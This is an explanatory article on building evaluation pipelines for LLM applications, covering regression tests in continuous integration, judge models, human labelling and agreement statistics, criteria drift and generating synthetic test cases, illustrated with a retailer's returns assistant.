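# Evaluation pipelines for LLM applications: judge models, human review and synthetic tests in continuous integration

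## What an evaluation pipeline for an LLM application does

An evaluation pipeline automatically runs a version of a large language model (LLM) application on a set of test cases, grades the outputs, and reports or acts on the results. Teams use it to test changes to the application, which includes the model, its prompt, the documents it retrieves, its tools and the code around them. Examples of LLM applications include a shop's support chatbot and a feature that summarises contracts. When a developer rewrites the chatbot's instructions or moves it to a newer model, the pipeline should catch a drop in quality before customers see it. The design borrows heavily from continuous integration, which software teams have practised for more than twenty years. People who build these pipelines often describe them as the same practice applied to a new kind of software, but how much a team can conclude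 from a passing test depends on whether that description is right.

### Continuous integration and regression tests

In continuous integration (CI), everyone on a team merges their code into a shared version at least once a day, and an automated build that includes tests checks every merge. In *Continuous Integration*, Martin Fowler (2024) recalls the alternative from a summer internship, where a warehouse of programmers had finished writing their separate parts and then spent several months trying to make them work together. Frequent merging makes faults quicker to find, because if the tests passed this morning and fail after lunch, the cause is somewhere in a few hours of work.

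The tests are small programs. A unit test checks one piece of code in isolation, such as whether the date function gives 31 March as the last day to return an item bought on 1 March with a 30-day return window. A regression test checks that something that worked before still works, and nearly any unit test becomes a regression test once the team keeps it and reruns it after each change. Developers commonly propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that the tests and a colleague check before it is merged into the shared code.

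Fowler wants a single test failure to fail the whole build ("99.9% green is still red") and the team to fix or withdraw the change at once. In return, he writes in *Self Testing Code*, the team can be confident that code that passes has no substantial defects. He also wants the first round of tests to finish in about ten minutes, with slower ones in a second stage, because developers are waiting for the results.

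An evaluation pipeline doesn't work if its tests fail at random. Fowler's *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests* (2011) calls such tests "useless" and warns that they also undermine the rest of the suite. If ten tests in a suite of 100 are non-deterministic, the team soon ignores every failure, including the real ones. Fowler recommends removing the randomness. If it comes from a remote service, the team replaces that service during the test with a stand-in that gives controlled replies.

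### Why exact-match tests fail

In an LLM application, the remote service is the language model. A stand-in with fixed replies is still useful for testing the code around the model, but it can't show the team how the model behaves. To learn that, the team has to run tests against the real model, where the ordinary method of comparing the output with a stored correct answer is difficult to apply.

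Exact text comparison can't reliably check an LLM application's answers, because "You have 30 days to send it back" and "Returns are open for 30 days after purchase" give a customer the same information in different words. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many answers are acceptable and which ones may depend on who is asking. Looser text comparison helps only a little. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports that earlier studies found a correlation of roughly 0.40 to 0.60 between human ratings and BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. One reason it is not higher is that sentences with opposite meanings can have almost the same wording, such as "You can return opened headphones" and "You can't return opened headphones."

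The same input can also produce different outputs. Developers used to limit this by setting the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, to zero. Commey notes that small differences remained even then because of hardware arithmetic and the way providers batch requests. Some current models no longer offer this option. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature. Even a little variation makes it impractical to require every test to pass. Suppose an application gives an acceptable answer 99% of the time on each of 200 independent test cases. The chance that all 200 pass in one run is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. The build would fail about seven times out of eight even if the application had not got worse.

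The provider can also change the model while the team's code stays the same. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured the effect on a simple task, labelling online comments as toxic or not, with five OpenAI models and four prompts. They treated each pair of models as a possible update, and 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update lost accuracy. Between the March and June 2023 versions of one model, which OpenAI swapped silently under the same name, one prompt fell from 76.7% to 67.1% on a set of 1,000 comments while another rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. These models are long obsolete, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones, but another finding is likely to last longer. When an update raised overall accuracy, it still broke at least one previously correct answer 87.9% of the time.

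A single newly failing case is therefore weak evidence that a version is worse. Ma and colleagues conclude that a test should cover a slice (a group of similar cases) and fail when the slice's score drops past a threshold. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same view and adds that a single score for the whole suite is too coarse to show which behaviour got worse.

Providers now offer some protection against unannounced model changes. OpenAI's *API Overview* advises developers to pin a dated model version and run their own evaluations, since behaviour may differ between versions. Pinning works only until OpenAI retires the version. Its *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice before a generally available model is removed, barring safety or compliance concerns, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 is scheduled for removal on December 11, 2026. Providers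 can also fix a model without changing its name. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and recommended that affected developers rerun their evaluations. Ordinary software has changing dependencies too, and Fowler recommends testing new versions of them daily, but a team can keep an old library indefinitely, which it can't do with a model that runs on a provider's computers.

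### Code checks, judges and people

Since no single comparison is enough, pipelines divide the grading. The cheapest part is the code check, a test that ordinary code can decide, such as whether the output is under the length limit or is valid JSON, the structured format that programs exchange. Commey puts the cost of exact match, the simplest code check, at about a cent per 1,000 outputs. Code can also check what the application did, not just what it wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a refund case in which code confirms that the assistant verified the customer's identity, that the refund was $100 or less, and that the database records it as processed. Code cannot decide whether a paragraph of free prose gives a particular customer the right advice.

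Most teams now use a judge for this, a language model that receives a criterion, the question, any reference material and the answer, and returns a verdict. In Anthropic's refund case, the judge decides whether the assistant explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. Commey reports a cost of $10 to $50 per 1,000 outputs from the literature, which already looks high. If each verdict takes 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output (tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge), 1,000 verdicts cost $9 with GPT-6 Sol and 45 cents with the small GPT-6 Luna at OpenAI's September 2026 prices. Price is no longer much of a reason to grade only a few outputs. But judges make mistakes, some of them systematic.

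Teams check a judge model against human labels, which are people's verdicts on outputs. By Commey's figures, these labels cost $1,000 or more per 1,000 outputs and take days to collect, so no team can get them for every output on every change. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the usual practice of reporting that the judge mostly agrees with people and then dropping the human ratings. Kim instead has the judge rate every output and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by a company that sells evaluation tools, human review was still slightly more widely used than judge models, at 59.8% against 53.3%.

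Synthetic cases are test inputs that a language model wrote, wholly or in part. They supply questions but don't grade anything. Writing hundreds of cases by hand is hard, so Anthropic's documentation suggests having its model Claude expand a small starting set. Generating 200 short questions costs around a dollar at current prices, but finding out whether they resemble what customers ask costs more.

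The graders work from different evidence, so they can't simply be ranked from worse to better. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, compared a release check on a marketing assistant with a judge on 60 cases and found very little agreement (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement). Maiorano attributes much of the disagreement to slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, which the judge couldn't detect because it saw only the text of the answer. The judge also found poor content that the structural checks had missed. One small study of one system does not establish how large the disagreement usually is, but other graders that read only the answer should also miss slow responses.

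### A change to a returns assistant

For example, a retailer might have a support assistant that answers questions about returns. Customers complain that its answers are too long, so a developer edits the prompt to ask for shorter ones and opens a pull request. No program code has changed, and the ordinary unit tests pass.

An edit like this looks harmless but may not be. When Commey added generic good-practice rules to the prompt of a small open model that had to answer from documents with citations, its passes fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes an example closer to the retailer's case, in which a prompt update dropped a reminder about policy. The measured rate of policy violations in the CI check rose from zero to 0.12, and the remedy was to undo the edit.

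The pull request therefore also starts the evaluation pipeline. It runs the same 200 test cases on the baseline, which is the version of the assistant customers now use, and the candidate, which has the new prompt. Each case holds a customer's question, the part of the returns policy that applies, and what an acceptable answer must contain. Code checks confirm that every reply arrived, is within the new length limit and links only to pages that exist. A judge then grades the 400 answers, which costs $3.60 with GPT-6 Sol on the assumptions above. If a call to the judge times out, the pipeline retries it and records an error if the retries also fail. Chrome for Developers' *Build your evaluation pipeline* warns against recording a failure instead, because that would make an outage look like a bad prompt. The same guide recommends storing the prompt, the model settings and the judge's version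 with the results, so that the team can later work out which of them changed.

The judge passes 156 of the baseline's answers and 152 of the candidate's, which is 78% against 76%.

The same totals could mean that four answers got worse and none got better, or that 24 got worse and 20 got better. Up to 48 answers could be newly failing. A member of the returns team therefore reads the cases where the verdict changed. Some short answers may have lost a condition the customer needed, such as that opened headphones are not returnable. Others may be correct and complete, and the judge may have preferred the longer version. Others might get a different verdict if the pipeline ran again. The criterion also gives the candidate no credit for shorter answers, even though shortening them was the purpose of the edit.

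The last step is the gate, the rule that turns results into a decision to release, hold or reject the change. This change would be rejected if the candidate had to score at least as well as the baseline, but released if the rule tolerated a drop of three points. Nothing so far shows which rule is better. If the change is released, the retailer can send it to a small share of customers first, keep a trace of each conversation (a record of the question, the retrieved policy text, the steps and the answer), and turn the failures it finds into new test cases.

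### Where the practice came from

The parts of an evaluation pipeline existed before teams combined them. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a framework for behavioural testing of language software that alters an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. For example, swapping one person's name for another in a film review should not change whether a program classifies the review as positive. Maiorano observes that this approach suited isolated tasks such as sentiment analysis better than whole conversations. In 2023 the work on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena popularised the use of strong language models to judge open-ended answers, and open-source evaluation tools such as OpenAI's Evals and Promptfoo appeared. Teams at Dropbox and other companies have since connected these kinds of tools to CI, so that a poor result can block a merge. In June 2026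 OpenAI announced that it would close its hosted Evals platform on November 30 and directed users to Promptfoo.

### What the comparison with CI requires

INNOQ's *Evals in die CI* (2026), from a German software consultancy, argues that evaluations belong in CI as protection against regressions, with a pass rate of nearly 100%. Anthropic gives the same figure for regression suites and keeps harder cases, which the application does not yet handle reliably, in a separate suite. That is sensible, but the returns assistant is far from ordinary CI. Its baseline of 78% counts as a failing build under Fowler's rule before anyone edits anything. The retailer is comparing two imperfect versions, and that comparison can serve as a CI test only if three conditions hold.

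Results need to be repeatable enough that rerunning the same version changes the score by less than the difference the team cares about. This is demanding for a single case, since by Anthropic's arithmetic an assistant that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. For this reason, Chrome for Developers suggests generating five to ten outputs per case, which multiplies the cost and the running time.

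The verdicts would also have to be reliable. Nobody disputes the failure when a date function returns the wrong day, but a judge's verdict is itself the output of a language model. If the returns judge were wrong about one answer in twenty, it would give 20 wrong verdicts across the 400 answers, five times the gap between the two versions. Errors that fall evenly on both versions would partly cancel, but a judge that favors long answers would not err evenly on this change.

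The test cases would also have to cover real use. Fowler calls a test suite sound if an imp sabotaging the code at random could do no damage without making a test fail. Conventional code has rough measures of this, such as the share of statements the tests execute. Huo and colleagues report that LLM agents, applications that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, have no widely accepted equivalent, and that teams rely on project-specific judgement. That judgement can be badly mistaken. According to the conference notes in 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype*, Lyft tested an assistant on simulated riders, released it, and found that it performed poorly. The simulated riders had been patient and polite and had explained their problems in detail, while real riders answered in one or two words.

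## Human review: finding failures, writing criteria and labelling outputs

A team can learn how customers use its application by reading traces of their conversations. Practitioners call this error analysis when it is done systematically. It comes before building the judge because it shows which faults are common or serious enough to test for. Later, the team needs people to label outputs so that it can check the judge. Both tasks depend on reviewers' judgement, which several recent studies have found to be less consistent than a test standard should be.

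### Reading traces

*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure borrowed from qualitative social research. The team starts with a representative sample of traces, or with synthetic conversations if the application has no users yet. Someone who knows the domain then reads each trace and writes a free-form note about what went wrong. For the returns assistant, the reviewer would be an experienced member of the returns team, who knows which mistakes cost money.

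The reader focuses on the first mistake, because it often causes the later ones. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones. The assistant retrieves the policy for laptops, tells her that she has 14 days and that opened items are fine, and offers her a shipping label. The reader sees three mistakes, but the useful note is "fetched the laptop policy". If the developer fixes the retrieval step, all three may disappear, whereas adding a line about headphones to the prompt would leave the assistant using the wrong policy.

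Next the reader groups the notes into failure types and counts them. A language model can help with the grouping, but Husain and Shankar advise reading and annotating at least 30 traces before looking at an AI agent's suggestions. After that the agent can search the remaining traces for likely examples of each failure, and the reader accepts or rejects what it finds. The reader stops when new traces no longer reveal new failure types or change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces.

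These numbers are rules of thumb, but some arithmetic supports them. If a fault occurs in 3% of conversations, 30 random traces will contain no example of it about 40% of the time, and 100 will contain none about 5% of the time. If it occurs in 1% of conversations, 100 random traces will contain no example more than a third of the time, which is a good reason to have an agent search for rare faults. Because the agent collects examples deliberately, its counts don't measure how often customers meet each fault, so a team that wants rates has to count faults in a random sample.

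### Turning failures into criteria

Suppose the returns specialist reads 100 random traces and finds a failure in 24 of them. The team might sort them like this:

| First thing that went wrong | Traces | Yes-or-no criterion | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a condition that affects this customer | 9 | Does the answer state every condition that decides whether this customer can return this item? | Judge |
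| Retrieved the wrong part of the policy | 6 | Does the retrieved text include the section named in the test case? | Code |
| Linked to a page that doesn't exist | 4 | Does every link open? | Code |
| Promised an exception | 3 | Does the answer offer only what the policy allows? | Judge, with frequent human audits |
| Sounded curt to an upset customer | 1 | None yet | Nobody; the team watches for more |
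| Told a customer to post a swollen battery | 1 | Does the answer tell the customer not to post the item? | A person, every time |

Not every failure type needs a test. Langfuse, a company whose software records traces, has its users decide for each type whether to fix it, measure it with an automated evaluator or only monitor it. The broken links may come from one outdated template, which a developer can correct in a few minutes. The code check takes so little effort that the team may as well keep it even after the fix.

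Code should decide anything a program can check directly. A judge model suits criteria that require reading but that a careful outsider could apply from their wording alone. A person should decide when the decision needs knowledge or authority that the team can't put into writing, or when one mistake could hurt somebody. The nine developers whom Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed for *Who Validates the Validators?* divided the work in much the same way, although one of them chose a judge whenever a suitable Python function didn't come to mind. That habit leads to using judges where code would be enough. For example, code can check whether the assistant read the right policy if each test case includes the correct section name.

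The wording of a criterion matters as much as the choice of grader. If the criterion is "Is the answer complete?", one reviewer may demand the whole policy while another accepts a single sentence. The version in the table limits the question to conditions that change the outcome for this customer, so a short answer can pass. A yes-or-no verdict loses information. One of the developers objected that failure is a spectrum, and that some criteria must always pass while others can sometimes fail. The team can deal with much of this by setting a separate tolerance for each criterion, for example accepting a few curt replies but no advice to post damaged batteries.

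### Criteria drift

The criteria in the table are probably less settled than they look. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 proposes criteria for a prompt and a developer edits them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions to a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match those marks. In their study, nine people who had built LLM applications at work each had up to 40 minutes to assemble checks for a prompt that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

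Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the listed items be proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether the model should be allowed to list Nike when the tweet said #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice marked an output bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. When participants were asked at the end whether the checks matched their own grades, their answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

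Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way people's criteria change as they grade outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out the criteria partly by grading, so the researchers conclude that nobody can settle them completely in advance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a study of nine people doing one short task, which most of them hadn't chosen. The researchers also argue that more time wouldn't have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, but the study was too short to test this.

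Some of the drift looks like learning. A developer who discovers the hashtag problem has found a gap in the instructions, and filling it improves the criterion. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the reviewer may have got used to the model's mistakes. In that case, relaxing the criterion is like changing a correct test so that a broken date function passes.

Later work found both kinds of change. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for an LLM's answers, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs. The experts wrote a lot before seeing any outputs. For example, one dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. After reading the outputs,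 experts added criteria for errors they found, such as a ban on the paleo diet when an answer had recommended it. But all the groups also began to base criteria on features the outputs happened to have, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone. Five language models given the same task mostly restated the prompt at first and the outputs later, and didn't add criteria for what was missing.

The study was small and its models are old, but a newer experiment suggests that a rubric written from the task alone still misses a lot. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol grade spreadsheets with two sets of criteria. With a rubric it had written from the task and the source workbook, the model passed 42.6% of the wrong outputs. With a rubric from a longer process, which repaired the criteria after comparing them with attempted solutions, it passed 29.5%. That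 process also had access to the changes in a reference solution, so the improvement can't be attributed to the attempted solutions alone, and repairs based on a single attempt made no difference to the grading. Attempts from three different models exposed more faults in the criteria. In an audit of 19 of the resulting repairs, AI reviewers judged 11 to be improvements and four to be harmful. Some of the harmful repairs accepted a mistake that all three models had made, much as the participants with the proper nouns may have done.

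Practising on more outputs doesn't eliminate reviewers' errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people assessing chatbots became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate, and that they often confused one criterion with another.

Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake. The dietitians' example supports a softer rule. The returns manager can write down on the first day what the policy and consumer law require, since neither depends on how the model behaves. The team should treat that list as a draft, read traces, and record a reason for each change. It can change a criterion to reflect what customers need, but should not change one because the model rarely meets it. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for judges, has teams report whether they changed their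 criteria while tuning the judge and how they decided to stop.

Each change to the criteria also makes the old grades out of date. If the specialist decides that an answer must mention the restocking fee, the team has to regrade the baseline under the new wording before comparing it with a candidate. Otherwise the candidate will look worse because it was graded against a stricter standard.

### Labelling outputs

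Once the team has reviewed a batch or two of new outputs without changing the criteria, it can start labelling. It picks outputs that nobody used while writing the criteria, shuffles baseline and candidate answers together, and removes anything that shows which version wrote them. Two reviewers then grade the same outputs separately. Three of Shankar's participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving one overall grade, so the form should ask about each criterion in turn.

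Reviewers need practice before the real labelling begins. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three researchers labelled teachers' messages to an AI assistant. They first completed three practice rounds, in which they discussed their disagreements and recorded their decisions on borderline cases in a shared guide.

Both reviewers save their labels before they talk to each other, because discussion can make a criterion look clearer than it is. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) discusses news summaries that experts rated twice, the second time while able to see their colleagues' first scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa. Some of the rise may come from corrected slips, but the higher agreement doesn't show that a new reviewer would apply the criteria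 the same way.

The reviewers then go through the outputs they disagree on. If one of them misread the answer, they correct the label. If the criterion allows both readings, they rewrite it and regrade the outputs it affects. If they disagree about what the shop owes its customers, someone with authority over the product has to decide. Husain and Shankar would ideally give the annotation to a single domain expert, whom they call a benevolent dictator. That person can settle disputes, but a second reviewer is still worth having. The judge will have only the written criterion to guide it, and the team can't tell whether the wording is sufficient until someone other than its author has tried to use it.

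Reviewers will still disagree about some outputs. In the three benchmarks that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines, human raters agreed only partly on 29% to 60% of the items and hardly at all on another 3% to 50%. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that evaluations should record such disagreement among experts. A retailer still needs a ruling on each disputed answer because it has to ship one assistant, but it can mark those answers as disputed and avoid penalising the judge model for departing from a nearly arbitrary ruling.

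### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers can agree on most outputs simply because most outputs are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes an output, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two members of the returns team each pass 90 of 100 answers, and they agree on 86. Their 14 disagreements must split evenly, because they passed the same number:

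| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| First reviewer fails | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the two reviewers had each passed 90% of the answers at random, they would both have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for 82% agreement by chance. Their actual agreement was 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. If each reviewer had passed half of the answers, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

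The table shows why the lower figure is fair. Of the 17 answers that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only three. The pipeline exists to find bad answers, and these reviewers rarely agree on which ones are bad. They should revisit the criterion before anyone tunes a judge to match their labels.

Kappa is unstable when failures are rare. If the reviewers had agreed on four more answers, it would have doubled to 0.44, so a team should report the counts next to it. Liu and colleagues had an extreme version of this problem. They had 72 possible labels and about two applied to each message, so reviewers would agree on nearly every label because neither had applied it. They divided the number of labels that both reviewers had applied by the number that either had applied. The same calculation for the failed returns answers gives 3/17, or 0.18.

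A high kappa wouldn't prove that the labels are right. In the same study, the human reviewers agreed with one another much more (a kappa of 0.52) than with five language models (0.30). That would normally count against the models, but an outside expert who compared sets of labels without knowing their source preferred the human and the machine labels about equally often, 51.5% to 48.5%. The reviewers shared a reading of several labels that the expert rejected. That was one expert's opinion, but two people trained at the same returns desk could easily share a mistaken habit too.

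### Keeping the judge's verdict out of sight

Reviewers who are shown the judge's verdict and asked to correct it may be more likely to agree with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people online to tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. When people could not see GPT-4's suggested tags, the group chose 40% of them. When people saw the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

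The team then measured the same GPT-4 model against both sets of labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct tags a model finds with the share of its tags that are correct, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster. The tagging was subjective and the workers weren't specialists, so a returns expert might be less swayed by suggestions, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the adopted tags were wrong. But labels made this way are no use for checking the judge that suggested them.

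The case for giving reviewers help from a model is stronger when there is a right answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and used it more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, the sort a pipeline would pass to a person. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance when it was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the model's output directly adopted its wrong answer more often than not.

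The retailer can therefore show its reviewers the customer's question, the answer and the relevant policy, but hide the judge model's verdict until they have saved their own. Comparing the verdicts is useful then. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which followed this order, the model caught some examples that the annotators had missed, and an expert then decided the cases where they disagreed.

### Experts and crowd workers

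Hiring online workers is cheaper than taking a specialist off the returns desk, but they may grade something different from what the specialist would. Narayanan's summaries came with ratings from three experts and five crowd workers on the same 1,600 texts. The experts' average scores had almost no correlation with the crowd's (0.07 at most on any of four qualities). Each crowd worker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with those of the others, so they weren't clicking at random. But the crowd's ratings didn't detectably depend on which of 16 systems had written the summary, while the experts' ratings did. A team that used this crowd to compare a baseline with a candidate would have learned nothing about the difference. Checking its judge against the crowd would also have misled the team, since one judge correlated at 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. This is a single dataset,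 and the two panels followed different procedures, which may explain part of the gap.

Other recent comparisons found smaller gaps in the same direction. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts that human coders had labelled for 14 published papers. Crowd workers agreed with the original coders less than language models did (average alpha of 0.20 against 0.33), although the crowd workers did better on three of the papers. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers graded 900 chatbot responses and agreed only weakly with one another, at 0.32.

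Ordinary customers can still contribute. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, lay users asked for plain language and clear layout from the start, while experts tended to think of these only after seeing the outputs. A retailer could ask customers whether they understood an answer and ask its returns team whether the answer was correct.

### Spending limited reviewer time

A specialist with two hours a week can read 80 answers at a minute and a half each. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) reports that Dropbox engineers manually reviewed 5% to 10% of their regression suite for each release. Which answers reviewers read matters at least as much as how many they read.

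Reviewing only the answers that the judge failed, though the most natural choice, misses the bad answers that it passed. Suppose the assistant gave 5,000 answers last week and the judge passed 4,000. The specialist reads 15 random answers that the judge failed and finds that three were fine, which suggests that it wrongly failed about 200. If she stopped there, she would conclude that the judge was too strict. She also reads 40 random answers that the judge passed and finds two bad ones, which suggests that customers received about 200 bad answers that the judge had passed. Two in 40 is a rough estimate (the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%), so she needs to combine audits from several weeks.

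The remaining 25 reviews can go where mistakes are more likely or more serious. She might use 15 for answers where two different judge models disagree, since one of them must be wrong about a yes-or-no criterion. Jain and colleagues found that dividing the rating work between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. These 15 can't replace the random audit, because judges can also make the same mistake. The last ten go to high-stakes conversations, such as those involving promised exceptions or damaged batteries. The team has decided that a person will check every report of a damaged battery, so the specialist should find more time if there are more than ten.

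She also has to record why she read each answer. The 25 targeted reviews will contain a higher proportion of failures than ordinary traffic, so including them in the pass rate would make the assistant look worse than it is. The methods in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) for correcting a judge's scores also depend on the human-labelled answers being a random sample.

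An overall agreement figure can hide a criterion on which the judge performs very poorly. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used automated judges to sort about 2.5 million responses by what the model had done, such as complying or refusing. One person then labelled 105 of them without AI help and left those labels unchanged after seeing the judges' answers. The judges agreed with the person on 72 of the 105 (69%), including 35 of the 38 responses the person had labelled as compliance but only five of the 27 labelled as safe help. With only one human rater, there is no way to tell who was right about the other 22. The retailer would see a similar pattern if its judge handled missing conditions well and promised exceptions badly, so the specialist needs to see enough answers of each kind to notice.

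## Building the evaluation set, including synthetic cases

Some of the labelled traces can become test cases once the returns specialist writes down what an acceptable answer must contain. But the retailer wants 200 cases, including some for situations no customer has raised yet. The rest can come from more traces, the specialist's own knowledge or a language model. The right number of cases depends on how small a change the retailer needs to detect.

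### Real, hand-written and synthetic cases

Traces are the best guide to what customers ask and how they word it, since questions written by a model can differ greatly from real ones. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot for students at a university faculty in Warsaw. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to write 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected another 322 by asking 89 students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but only 8% of the generated ones. Every generated question had an answer in the documents, while nearly half of the students' questions needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to one page. People may write more briefly in a survey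 than in a chat, so the difference in length could be smaller in live use.

Traces have gaps too, with few examples of rare problems and none about a product that goes on sale next month. Before the application launches, there are no traces. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Dropbox started testing its assistant with public question sets, then added the most common queries from employees trying it out.

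Hand-written cases cover problems that someone can foresee. The specialist knows that day 30 and day 31 need different answers, and that a swollen battery needs a test case even if only one customer has ever mentioned one. But writing cases is slow, and someone who knows the policy by heart finds it hard to write like a confused customer. A model can quickly generate synthetic cases for every section of the policy, but they depend on its assumptions about who the customers are.

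The retailer might take 100 cases from traces, write 30 and generate 70. It should label each case with its source and report the groups separately, because generated cases tend to spread more evenly over the policy than customers' questions do. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of common questions acceptably and 60% of rare ones, and common questions make up 80% of conversations. Customers would get an acceptable answer 88% of the time, but a set split equally between common and rare questions would give a pass rate of about 78%.

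### Privacy limits on traces

A customer's conversation with a retailer about a return can contain a name, an address, an order number and sometimes a medical reason for the return. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a lawful basis for using personal data, to use no more than it needs and to delete it when the purpose has ended. A customer who asks about a refund hasn't obviously agreed to have the conversation kept for years as a test case. The data remain personal even if the retailer replaces the customer's name with a code, as long as it can link the code back to the customer.

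Dropbox anonymised its employees' queries before using them. The retailer can similarly swap names, addresses and order numbers for invented ones in the same format. It should keep the details that affect the answer, such as the number of days since purchase. A person should then read the result, because software that searches for names and numbers won't flag "I'm the only vet in the village", which identifies someone. If too much of the message is personal, the specialist can write a new one that raises the same problem.

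Teams often store evaluation sets in code repositories, which keep deleted files in their history, and the pipeline may send a copy of every case to an outside company that runs the model. A deletion request is much easier to honour if each case records which trace it came from.

### Generating cases step by step

If the retailer simply asks a model for 70 questions about returns, it may get the same ten questions several times. A more reliable method begins with a list of the ways customers' messages differ. The returns team might choose five types of customer, eight requests, four ways of writing and three complications, preferring values that appeared in its error analysis. That gives 5 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 480 combinations. The team doesn't need all of them, because about 40 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of values at least once. The other 30 cases can go to combinations that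 caused trouble before.

Some combinations make no sense, so the team writes rules to remove them. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) did this for an in-car assistant that recommends places to drive to. One of its rules drops the type of food when the driver is looking for a car repair shop.

The model then writes one message for each combination. Sorokin and colleagues' prompt for the car assistant set a 12-word limit, asked the model to sound human and included ten example requests. The retailer can use real customers' messages as its examples, with personal details removed. The retailer should describe the customer's situation to the model without showing it the policy, and the third case below shows why.

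| Combination | Message the model wrote | Reference answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer, headphones, hurried, box opened | "opened the headphones can i still send them back" | No, opened headphones are not returnable | Keep |
| Gift recipient, laptop, chatty, close to a deadline | "My aunt bought me a laptop 20 days ago and I've only switched it on once. Could I return it?" | Model's version: yes, within 30 days. Corrected: no, laptops have a 14-day limit | Keep after correction |
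| Regular customer, headphones, formal, box opened | "Does the hygiene exclusion override the standard return window for opened audio accessories?" | No refund, because the exclusion applies | Reject |

The third message is grammatical and the policy answers it, but customers don't know that the policy has a "hygiene exclusion", and anyone who did would hardly need to ask. The question also contains the exact words the retrieval step needs to search for. The team can reject this case without losing coverage, because the first case already tests the same rule in words a customer might use.

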